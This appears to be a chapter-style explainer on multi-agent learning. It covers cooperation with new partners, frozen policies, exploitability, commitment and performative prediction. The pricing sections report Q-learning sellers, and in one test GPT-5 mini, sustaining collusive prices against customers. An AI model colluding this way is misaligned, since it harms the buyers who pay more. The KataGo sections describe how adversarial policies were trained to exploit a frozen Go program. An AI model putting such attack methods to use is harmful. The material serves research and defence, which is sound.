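Developers can vary the kitchens a policy trains in as well as its partners. In 2025, Jha and colleagues found that self-play across many generated kitchens could produce a policy that cooperated well with new people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). This may work because a habit such as always walking clockwise is of little use in a kitchen with no ring to walk around.

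Changing the layout does not remove every arbitrary choice. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a foraging task where, much as in the two-action game, two players earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two goals. A self-play policy trained on many layouts handled new goal positions, but its score fell when it had a new partner. Their own method varies both layouts and partners. They first train six partners by self-play across many layouts and save early, middle and late copies of each. They then train a new policy with those frozen copies, also across many layouts, and have it predict what will happen next. When both the goals and the partner were new, the policy trained only on varied layouts scored about half as much as this one.

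Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with six policies in two kitchens. The combined method scored significantly higher than the other five, even though four of those had trained in the kitchens used in the test and it had not. Every kitchen used the same ingredients and rules, so the experiment does not show how the combined method would do with a different task.

A pool can contain many different movements and still lack an important kind of partner. Two cooks may take different routes while both only carry onions. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, therefore asked a language model to describe different ways of playing and to write each one as a program. They trained a policy with these programs and tested it with scripted partners that they had kept out of training. For each of five runs, they recorded the score with the partner that gave the worst result:

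| Average worst-partner score | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Partners written by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at one of four landmarks | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Collecting food together | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Overcooked | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 |

In Overcooked, the policies trained with self-play and fictitious co-play put almost no onins in the pots when working with unfamiliar partners, so if the partner didn't add onions either, no soup was made. The policy trained with the new method divided its work fairly evenly among the four jobs. The new method's advantage is less certain than the averages suggest, because its Overcooked result had a standard deviation of 44.6 across the five runs, larger than the average itself. The test may also favour it, since both its training partners and the test partners were programs written by hand or by machine. Varied partners matter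 much less in some games than in others, as the food task shows.

### When self-play is enough

LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, argue that ordinary training can already prepare a policy for new teammates. They used independent PPO (IPPO), in which each team member has its own network and learns separately. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. The team had two drones that chased moving targets and two observers that made targets visible to nearby drones.

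In the test, a policy trained by a different algorithm replaced one team member in each episode. The replacement did no visible harm to the independent PPO team, which averaged 129.38 points with it and 125.06 without it. A second team, which had trained with a rotating set of teammates, averaged 174.52 with the replacement but needed three times as much training in total.

LeRoy and Kolb conclude that the two methods perform similarly, because the difference between their scores, 129.38 and 174.52, is not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the methods are equal, since the team with varied teammates scored 35% more and the standard deviations (153.70 and 180.29) were so large that the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The comparison with and without the stranger supports their case better, though it covers only one game, one unfamiliar algorithm and one replaced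 member out of four.

LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learners avoid private conventions because their teammates keep changing during training. But the players in ordinary self-play change too, and they still formed conventions in Hanabi, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The game may matter more, because an observer that finds a target helps any drone nearby, whether or not they have agreed on a signal. LeRoy and Kolb also tested a method in which team members of the same type share a network. It averaged only 6.00 with the stranger, but it had done just as badly with its own team, so this result is weak evidence about conventions.

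### Two sellers who trained together

In a market, a convention between two AI systems can benefit them at their customers' expense. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) studies this in a simulated market that Calvano and colleagues popularized in 2020. Two sellers of similar products set their prices simultaneously each period. Each unit costs 1 to make. Each seller chooses among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97 and sees only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states.

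Each seller uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run profit from charging price a in state s. After each period, it corrects the entry it has just used, much as Lyft's system corrects its estimates after a match:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the profit, α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The seller often tries random prices early in training, then does so less and less until it almost always charges the price with the highest estimate.

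If the sellers met only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.473. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.925. The *collusion index* places the average price p̄ between the two:

CI = (p̄ − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

The index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs for two million periods each, then froze the tables and switched off the random prices. The pairs, which nobody had programmed to collude, reached an average index of 0.669, equivalent to a price of about 1.775.

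They then randomly matched sellers from different pairs 2,000 times, with the tables still frozen. The index fell to 0.134, equivalent to a price of about 1.534. In 7.4% of the matches, the average price was below the Nash price. Even when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, the index was only 0.138, so agreeing on the price was not enough to keep it high.

This happens because the tables are unreliable for most of the 225 states. As random prices become rarer in training, a pair visits only a few states, and the entries for the rest stay close to their starting values or reflect a handful of trials. A stranger's response can take the new pair into one of those states, where each table gives a nearly arbitrary price. This leads to another unfamiliar state, and the two may never return to the high price that both had learned.

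### Why the high price lasts

A high price gives each seller a reason to undercut the other. Under the experiment's demand formula, each earns about 0.32 per period if both charge 1.775. A seller that cut its price to 1.62 while the other kept charging 1.775 would earn about 0.35 in that period. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish such cuts. When the experimenters forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then went back to the high price.

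The new experiment reproduced this in nearly all pairs. But when the experimenters forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other seller also responded by cutting its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In 914 pairs, all 225 states led back to the same price or the same repeating cycle of prices. Such a pair returns to its usual prices after any disturbance, so the return is not evidence that one seller is punishing the other.

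A single price cut followed by a return to the old policy lost money in 92% of pairs. To check whether other deviations were profitable, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treated the frozen partner as part of the environment, which left a Markov decision process small enough to solve exactly. The best policy against a seller's own training partner earned, on average, 17.5% more discounted profit than the policy the seller had learned. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of 1,024 pairs.

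The high prices were therefore stable but not an equilibrium. They lasted because the sellers stopped experimenting before they found the profitable deviation, and freezing their policies prevented them from finding it later. The gain from deviating depends on how training ended. In five pairs trained until their policies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain was 10.4%.

### What freezing changes

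*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) reported much the same result from an earlier test with 20 possible prices. Its index was between 0.70 and 0.87 for sellers who had trained together, but it compares profits instead of prices, so these values are not directly comparable with 0.669 and 0.134. When frozen sellers met sellers they had not trained with, profits fell on average to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the sellers played.

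Eschenbaum and colleagues also let the sellers keep updating their tables after the switch, though without trying random prices. Collusion still broke down at first, but eventually returned to a fairly high level. Calvano and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when sellers kept learning. The sellers' extra profit, on a scale from Nash to monopoly, fell from 85% to about 20% and then partly recovered.

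So the sellers failed with unfamiliar rivals whether or not they could still learn, but the frozen ones also had no chance to form a new convention. That chance may be worth little in practice, because the recovery took tens of thousands of periods. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, 50,000 periods would take almost a year, and the two million periods of training would take 38 years.

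A frozen policy can also keep working with strangers if it depends less on its training partner. In another version of the experiment, Eschenbaum and colleagues let each seller see only its own previous price, so it could no longer fit its behaviour to the details of a rival's responses. These sellers learned to charge high prices only in some versions of the market, mainly those with higher costs. Where they did, prices stayed high with strangers. Eschenbaum and colleagues think regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their software, since similar restrictions could let separately trained programs collude.

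Customers benefit when the sellers' coordination breaks down with unfamiliar rivals, because the price they pay falls from 1.775 to 1.534. In Overcooked, by contrast, everyone loses when a convention fails, because the players don't produce soup.

### From a table to a real market

The simulation has two sellers with constant costs and customers who never change, which is rare in real markets. It also relies on a small table. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the sellers 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, even the pairs that had trained together reached an index of only 0.23. A neural network can apply what it learned in one state to similar states. This might help it respond more sensibly to an unfamiliar seller's prices, or it might lead it to repeat a mistake in more states, and tests on tables cannot show which.

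It is also unclear how many firms freeze their pricing software. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the frozen case is the one that matters, because a firm trains its policy offline before using it. Eschenbaum and colleagues agree that firms train offline but think they would probably keep updating the policy as new data came in. Bichler and colleagues say there is little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in real pricing.

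Prices in real markets sometimes rise when competitors adopt pricing software. Bichler and colleagues describe a study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, in which margins rose by 28% when two local competitors both adopted such software. Stations without a local competitor showed no change, which suggests that the increase came from how the two programs or their owners responded to each other. The margins do not show whether the software was still learning, or whether the increase would have lasted if one station had changed its program.

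## Opponents that adapt to a fixed policy

Unlike the strangers in the previous section, some opponents study a frozen policy, and they have time to look for its weaknesses because it doesn't change. In the pricing experiments, a seller playing the best reply to its frozen training partner earned 17.5% more profit than it did with the policy it had learned. But an opponent's adaptation can also benefit the fixed policy, as when a driver learns to make room for a car that never waits.

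### Finding a best response

A co-player that never changes is in effect part of the environment, which makes training easier for a developer. Once the developer freezes the finished policy, an opponent has the same advantage and can use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a best response to it.

*Exploitability* measures how much that search could gain. Take a two-player zero-sum game, and let v* be what the first player earns on average when both players follow an equilibrium. If the first player freezes a policy π and the second plays a best response b(π), the first player falls short of v* by:

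δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here v(π, b(π)) is the first player's average payoff. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines the exploitability of a pair of policies, one for each player, as the average of their shortfalls.

In rock-paper-scissors, where a win earns 1 and a loss −1, v* is 0. Suppose a frozen policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it gains an average of 0.25 per round, which is the policy's shortfall. The shortfall would be 1 for a policy that always played rock, and 0 for one that chose all three equally often.

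Ordinary matches can hide how badly a fixed policy would do against an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning algorithm to train a policy for Leduc poker, a much simplified form of poker. A nearly optimal player won 0.72 per game from it, but best responses, the strategies that win the most against that particular policy, would have won an average of 2.39. The nearly optimal player was hard to beat, but it did not look for its opponent's mistakes.

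Nobody can calculate an exact best response in a game as large as two-player no-limit poker, which has around 10^160 decision points. Timbers and colleagues therefore trained an opponent to approximate one. Its winnings give a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more. In Leduc poker, where the exact figure can be calculated, the trained opponent achieved 93% of it.

In chess or Go, a strong program that loses to one line of play can have the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs before it wins. They tried this on their own version of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns such games by self-play. In chess, the opponent learned to beat an early copy but not later ones, perhaps because it never won a game against them that it could learn from. In Go, it found a highly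 effective exploit that depended on the scoring rules computers use. Human players would have removed some doomed stones at the end and counted the game as a win for AlphaZero.

### Training against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to download. Their first attack relied on the scoring rules, but they also found a weakness in Go programs unrelated to those rules. They assumed that KataGo's weights would stay fixed. They could run its network on any position but did not use the weights directly, so anyone with a copy of the program could have done the same.

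The attacking policy, or *adversary*, began with random weights. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so that it learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. It predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's replies. Since an adversary that loses every game learns little, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win. They later let KataGo search further ahead.

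The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games in the next test.

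They trained a second adversary against the program with the new rule, using 2,223 processor-days, or 14% of KataGo's computation. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often saw the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary also beat KataGo without the added rule:

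| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million took more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer, so extra search was not a practical defence.

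The adversary beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but it lost to human amateurs. It was therefore not a stronger Go player in general. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium that no opponent could exploit. KataGo's training had clearly not reached one, despite using more than 15,000 processor-days.

People could copy the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Others have since used the method against several other strong Go programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had not trained against, so the human players were better than the network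 at applying the method to other programs.

The weakness came from KataGo's training, but freezing KataGo let the adversary practise against an opponent that did not change. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that a changing opponent is harder to exploit, since an adversary that could beat an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones. But the final adversary also beat a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, so ordinary updates had left the ring weakness in place through most of that training.

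### Defences against the ring attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days against the newer networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the May network, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

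Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new adversaries against the defended program. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's existing convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional network might judge groups of stones by a local method that fails on large ones.

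| Defence | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

In all three tests, the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move. The transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days, but Tseng and colleagues estimate that it played at the level of top human players when it searched 32,768 positions per move. It still failed, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause of the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that has the same strengths and judges positions the same way may never expose the error.

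The extra training did make some attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a further adversary, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. A different adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network without using a ring. It got KataGo to give up two stones in a position where the rules against repetition then prevented the usual recapture. This adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo searching 512 positions per move, but was much less effective when KataGo searched further.

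KataGo also adapted easily to an adversary that had stopped learning. In the arms race, each improved version was quickly winning over 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained to beat. Finding new adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. In this contest, whichever side trained last had the advantage, and an attacker can always train after the defender is released.

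Tseng and colleagues suggest faster methods of finding attacks, training methods other than simple self-play, and defences that update the program while an attacker is learning. Continual updates would remove the fixed target, but they would also let an attacker influence what the program learns, as users can by corrupting a live system's feedback.

### What a fixed policy can gain

Go is a zero-sum game, so whatever an adaptive opponent gains, the fixed policy loses. In the merging game, a fixed policy can benefit when others adapt to it. If other drivers know that a car always goes, they do best to yield, and the car earns 1. If they know that it always yields, they go first, and it earns 0. Two cars that always go earn −10 each.

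*Commitment* means fixing one's policy where others can observe it and respond. In a *Stackelberg game*, which takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses a best response. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage with this game, where the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
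|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader chooses down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader earns 1 more from up than from down, whichever column the follower chooses. If the leader can revise its choice, it will choose up, so the follower will choose left and both will earn 1. This pair of choices is the game's only Nash equilibrium. If the leader instead commits to down, the follower chooses right and the leader earns 2.

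The leader can do better still by choosing at random. If it commits to down 51% of the time, the follower expects 0.51 from right and 0.49 from left, and so chooses right. The leader then averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2, or 2.49. A system that kept adjusting its weights towards higher reward would drift towards up, because up gives a higher reward than down for any fixed choice by the follower. The follower would then switch to left, and the system would end up with 1 instead of the 2.49 that freezing would have preserved.

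An optimal commitment is worth at least as much to the leader as any Nash equilibrium of the same game. The proof is short:

1. Take any Nash equilibrium, in which the leader plays x and the follower plays y.
2. By definition, y is a best response to x.
3. If the leader commits to x, the follower can therefore do no better than y, and the leader receives its equilibrium payoff.
4. The leader may have a better commitment than x, so the best one is worth at least this much.

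von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extend the comparison to correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.

When the leader's best commitment is a single action, with no randomisation, it usually achieves only what was already possible in equilibrium. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) proves that such a commitment and the follower's best response form a Nash equilibrium, except in games with certain kinds of ties. In the merging game, one car going while the other yields was already an equilibrium, and commitment determines which car goes.

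### When commitment works

The third step of the proof assumes that a follower who is indifferent between several responses chooses the one that is best for the leader. Game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, as defined in *Pure or Unstable* (2026). In Conitzer's game, a leader who chooses up exactly half the time leaves the follower indifferent, and earns 2.5 only if the follower chooses right. Choosing down slightly more often removes the tie and barely reduces the leader's payoff.

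The follower must also be able to observe the policy. A follower who sees only a few random choices may misjudge their probabilities, and *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the ideal commitment can then do badly. Suppose the leader in Conitzer's game chooses up half the time, and the follower responds to the frequencies it sees in ten rounds. About 38% of the time, the follower will see up more than five times and choose left. The leader's average then falls from 2.5 to about 1.75, even if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. If the leader chooses up only 30% of the time, the follower makes this mistake only about 5% of the time, and the leader averages about 2.2.

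*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) analyses games in which the leader is a defender who spreads protection over several targets, and an attacker may or may not have observed the arrangement. For one class of these games, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use it without knowing whether the attacker has observed it.

Freezing a system's weights is only a partial commitment if the developer can still change its instructions or release a new version. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study leaders who can promise only that their action will lie within a certain set. If the available promises divide the actions into separate intervals, the leader does at least as well as in the worst outcome of simultaneous play, and no better than with full commitment. With other sets of promises, the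 leader can do worse than in any outcome of simultaneous play.

The committed policy also has to be good. A car that always yields is as predictable as one that never does, but it waits at every merge. In a zero-sum game, even the best commitment gets no more than the equilibrium payoff, so making a policy public has no strategic benefit. Anyone could study KataGo's policy, for example, and this only helped its attackers.

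Finally, the other players must respond. Suppose a fraction r of other drivers always go, perhaps because their cars run fixed policies of their own, while the rest yield to a car that always goes. As in the original merging game, going is better than yielding on average only if r is below 1/11. The first developer to commit its car to always going does well, but if several do the same, their cars soon make up more than a tenth of the traffic, and always going becomes worse than always yielding.

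### Steering an opponent that learns

A follower may not be able to inspect the leader's policy, but it can learn the best response by playing. Researchers often assume that such a learner has *no regret*. Its regret after T rounds is:

Regret = max over actions i of Σ [r(i, t) − r(iₜ, t)], summed over the rounds t = 1 to T

Here r(i, t) is what action i would have earned in round t, and iₜ is the action the learner chose. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average regret per round close to 0 over a long game, so playing any single action throughout would not have earned much more per round.

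*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) explains that a no-regret learner facing a fixed policy must converge to a best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player facing such a learner can therefore average almost as much as it would from an optimal commitment. Under mild conditions, this holds whichever no-regret algorithm the learner uses. In the merging game, a learner that keeps meeting a car that always goes will learn to yield and earn 0, while the car earns 1. Each step improves the learner's own payoff, but it ends up in the equilibrium that favours the other car.

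Sometimes the other player can do even better by changing its policy at the right moment. The following game adapts an example by Deng and colleagues, with one small payoff set to 0.1. In each entry, the first number is the payoff to the player who steers, and the second is the payoff to the learner.

| | Learner chooses left | Learner chooses middle | Learner chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering player chooses top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
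| Steering player chooses bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No commitment earns the steering player more than 0 in this game. If it chooses bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the steering player loses 2. If it chooses bottom less often, its average payoff is not positive whether the learner plays left or right.

Suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always chooses the action with the highest total payoff so far. Many common no-regret algorithms come close to this rule, and Deng and colleagues call them *mean-based*. The steering player chooses top for the first 500 rounds. The learner settles on left, whose total climbs to 50, while the total for middle falls to −500 and the total for right stays at 0. The steering player then plays bottom for the remaining 500 rounds.

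For the next 50 rounds, left's total falls from 50 to 0 but remains the highest. After that, right has the highest total, because middle needs all 500 rounds to climb back to 0. The learner therefore chooses right for about 450 rounds, and the steering player earns 2 each time. That player ends with about 900, or 0.9 per round, whereas no fixed policy could have earned it more than 0.

The learner finishes with a total of 0. Middle and right would each also have earned 0 over the whole game, and left would have earned −450, so the learner has no regret. But choosing middle in the 450 rounds when it chose right would have earned it 450 more. It failed to respond to the change in the second half because it was still giving weight to results from the first.

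An algorithm with *no swap regret* avoids this trap. It also ensures that, for each action, switching to another in the rounds when it used that action would have gained little on average. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an opponent can earn no more from such a learner than from an optimal commitment. The same limit holds in zero-sum games and when the learner has only two actions, as in the merging game. There the limit is 1 per merge, which the car that always goes already earns.

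Steering also has limits. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners where the steering player cannot secure the Stackelberg value and can guarantee only a version of it based on correlated equilibrium. The steering player also needs to know the learner's payoffs or discover the best commitment by playing. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), if the learner is mean-based, the number of rounds needed to discover that commitment grows exponentially with the number of actions in some games. A learner with no swap regret is harder to trick, but in the same games the steering player can find the best commitment against it much sooner.

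### Bach or Stravinsky

*Opponent shaping* means choosing a policy for its effect on what the other player learns. An ordinary best response treats the opponent's policy as fixed, while a shaping policy is a best response to the opponent's learning algorithm. *Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains this with the example of two friends who want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

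| | Second friend chooses Bach | Second friend chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First friend chooses Bach | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First friend chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose the first friend learns from rewards and the second knows it. The second friend chooses Stravinsky every time. The first friend earns nothing by choosing Bach, so learns to choose Stravinsky and earns 1, while the second friend earns 2.

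In this example, the second friend only has to keep choosing Stravinsky, and the plan works because the first friend learns. If the first friend's policy were frozen on Bach, the second friend would earn 0 forever by holding out for Stravinsky, and would do best to choose Bach and earn 1. The first friend would then earn 2. So freezing can protect a player from being shaped, but two friends who are each frozen on their own favourite never meet.

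Shaping can also benefit both players. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests it could lead other learning agents to cooperate even when nobody controls their design or goals. Shaping becomes harder to work out if both players try to shape each other, because each then has to model how the other models its learning.

### Choosing whether to update

In these examples, someone other than the players decides which one learns and which stays fixed. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) instead lets each player choose a type of pretrained policy and a rule for updating it during play. The paper simulates the combinations of these choices and then looks for equilibria among them.

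Their introductory example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. With common textbook payoffs, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0.

*Tit-for-tat* copies the other player's previous move, while *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its own last action after a good payoff (3 or 5) and changes it after a poor one. Both cooperate with a copy of themselves, but they respond differently to a player who always defects. With a discount factor of 0.95, and with both policies cooperating at the start, the other player's total payoffs are:

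| | Against tit-for-tat | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Other player always cooperates | 60 | 60 |
| Other player always defects | 24 | 61 |

A player facing tit-for-tat does best by cooperating. Win-stay, lose-shift is exploitable because it returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. Defecting against it raises the defector's total by only 1 but lowers the policy's total from 60 to about 10.

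Luo and colleagues paired win-stay, lose-shift with tit-for-tat, gave each a slow or fast update rule, and compared the results after 80 rounds. In the equilibrium they found, win-stay, lose-shift updates its policy while tit-for-tat stays the same, and the pair cooperates. This makes sense because tit-for-tat already gives its partner a reason to cooperate and could lose that property by changing, while win-stay, lose-shift has a weakness that learning can fix.

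They then applied the idea to the pricing market from the previous section, with 1,000 policies from 500 training runs. Some policies colluded little with their training partners, some colluded but could be exploited by a best response, and some colluded and held up well against a best response. Sellers combined these policies with Q-learning at a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. Each contest lasted 10,000 periods, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

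When both sellers had costs of 1, one equilibrium had each of them choose an exploitable colluding policy and the fastest learning rate. This gave about 70% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. A policy with weaknesses benefited from learning quickly, while robust colluding policies tended to do better with slow learning. With other costs, sellers favoured the slowest rate much more. These figures come from equilibria in which sellers choose at random among several options:

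| Costs | Probability of choosing the slowest learning rate |
|---|---|
| Both sellers 1 | 13% |
| Both sellers 0.8 | about 84% |
| Costs differ: seller with cost 1 | 100% |
| Costs differ: seller with cost 0.8 | 91% |

Lower costs make undercutting more profitable, and Luo and colleagues think this leads sellers to protect themselves against exploitation instead of adapting towards higher prices. When costs differed, the seller with lower costs mostly chose a competitive policy, and collusion broke down. Shortening the contest to 3,000 periods also favoured robust policies, since sellers had less time to recover from a bad start.

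These results support slow learning more directly than freezing, because even the slowest learning rate in the pricing game was above zero. The sellers also knew each other's costs, which real firms may not. But the comparison covers a choice that most experiments on pricing algorithms leave out, and it shows that the better update rule depends on the starting policy.

A policy that works only with its partners is risky, as a test with a second algorithm shows. That algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), chooses the price with the highest estimated profit after adding a bonus for prices it has rarely tried. Sellers using it colluded more than the Q-learners did. But when Luo and colleagues allowed sellers to use a Q-learner with random starting values and a fast learning rate, it was a best response to most of the UCB strategies. The same Q-learner had done badly against pretrained Q-learners.

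They also tested the language model GPT-5 mini, whose weights stayed fixed while it read a growing record of earlier prices. In games of 50 periods with only four possible prices, some versions sustained nearly full collusion. One version that had read a record of play against tit-for-tat could return to high prices even after a long spell of competition.

### When staying fixed is the better choice

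Opponents with enough time to study a frozen policy will eventually find a best response to it, and the policy will then earn its payoff against that response. This payoff determines the policy's exploitability in a zero-sum game and its value as a commitment in other games. KataGo lost most of its games against a good enough attacker, the car that always goes earns 1, and Conitzer's leader earns 2.49. A developer can estimate this payoff before release by training an opponent against the finished policy, as Timbers and colleagues did. If the game is not zero-sum, the developer should train the opponent to maximise its own reward, because an opponent that tries only to hurt the policy would never yield at the merge.

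Staying fixed is better when this payoff is higher than what the system could expect if it kept learning. That is most likely when others can see the policy and gain by accommodating it, or when further learning would lead the system to give way, as in Bach or Stravinsky. Staying fixed is also reasonable in a zero-sum game if the policy is close to an equilibrium, because an adaptive opponent can then gain little. The estimate is less reliable for large games, where a developer's trained opponent may miss an exploit that someone else finds later, so a Go program that people are actively attacking needs new versions even if it performed well in every test before release.

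A policy that is good for its owner may still be bad for everyone else. Other drivers have to wait for the car that always goes, and customers pay more when two sellers have a robust agreement. Regulators may therefore have reason to object to a commitment that a developer would rationally keep.

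## Populations that respond to a deployed model

A deployed model can change how people behave even if nobody is trying to beat it. When a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, the street becomes busy. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something instead of describing something.

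A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Traffic forecasts tend to have the opposite effect, because drivers avoid roads that are predicted to be congested. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) calls such predictions self-negating.

### Data that depend on the model

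Perdomo and colleagues replace the usual fixed distribution of data with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, its *performative risk* is:

PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], where z comes from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice because changing the model changes both the errors it makes on a given set of cases and which cases it receives.

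A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A developer who retrains a stable model on those data gets the same model back.

The two can differ, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Half of a bank's borrowers have steady work and half do not. The bank forecasts that a share ½ + θ of those with steady work will repay, and a share ½ − θ of the others. A higher forecast brings a lower interest rate, which makes repayment more likely, so the true shares are ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.2θ).

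| | Stable model (θ = 0.25) | Optimal model (θ = 0.33) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady work: forecast | 75% | 83% |
| Steady work: share who repay | 75% | 77% |
| Other borrowers: forecast | 25% | 17% |
| Other borrowers: share who repay | 25% | 23% |
| Average squared error | 0.188 | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecasts are too extreme, but the interest rates based on them widen the gap in default rates between the two groups, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. The model is optimal only in that it minimizes the bank's forecasting error, and it does so partly by causing more defaults among the weaker borrowers.

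### When repeated retraining settles down

Suppose a model forecasts a quantity whose average is 10 + eθ, where θ is the forecast and e measures how strongly people respond to it. Each time the developer retrains the model, the new forecast is the average that the old one produced. If e is 0.5 and the first forecast is 0, the next forecasts are 10, 15 and 17.5, and they continue to approach 20. A forecast of 20 is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 is 20. If the developer freezes the forecast at 10, the average is 15, so the forecast stays 5 too low.

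If e is 1.2, retraining gives forecasts of 10, 22 and 36.4, and they keep growing. There is a stable forecast at −50, but each round of retraining multiplies the distance from it by 1.2. In practice the growth would eventually stop, because people cannot keep responding in proportion forever.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The constants have these meanings:

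- ε is the *sensitivity* of the population. If the parameters change by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The proof measures this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift the probability in one distribution to obtain the other.
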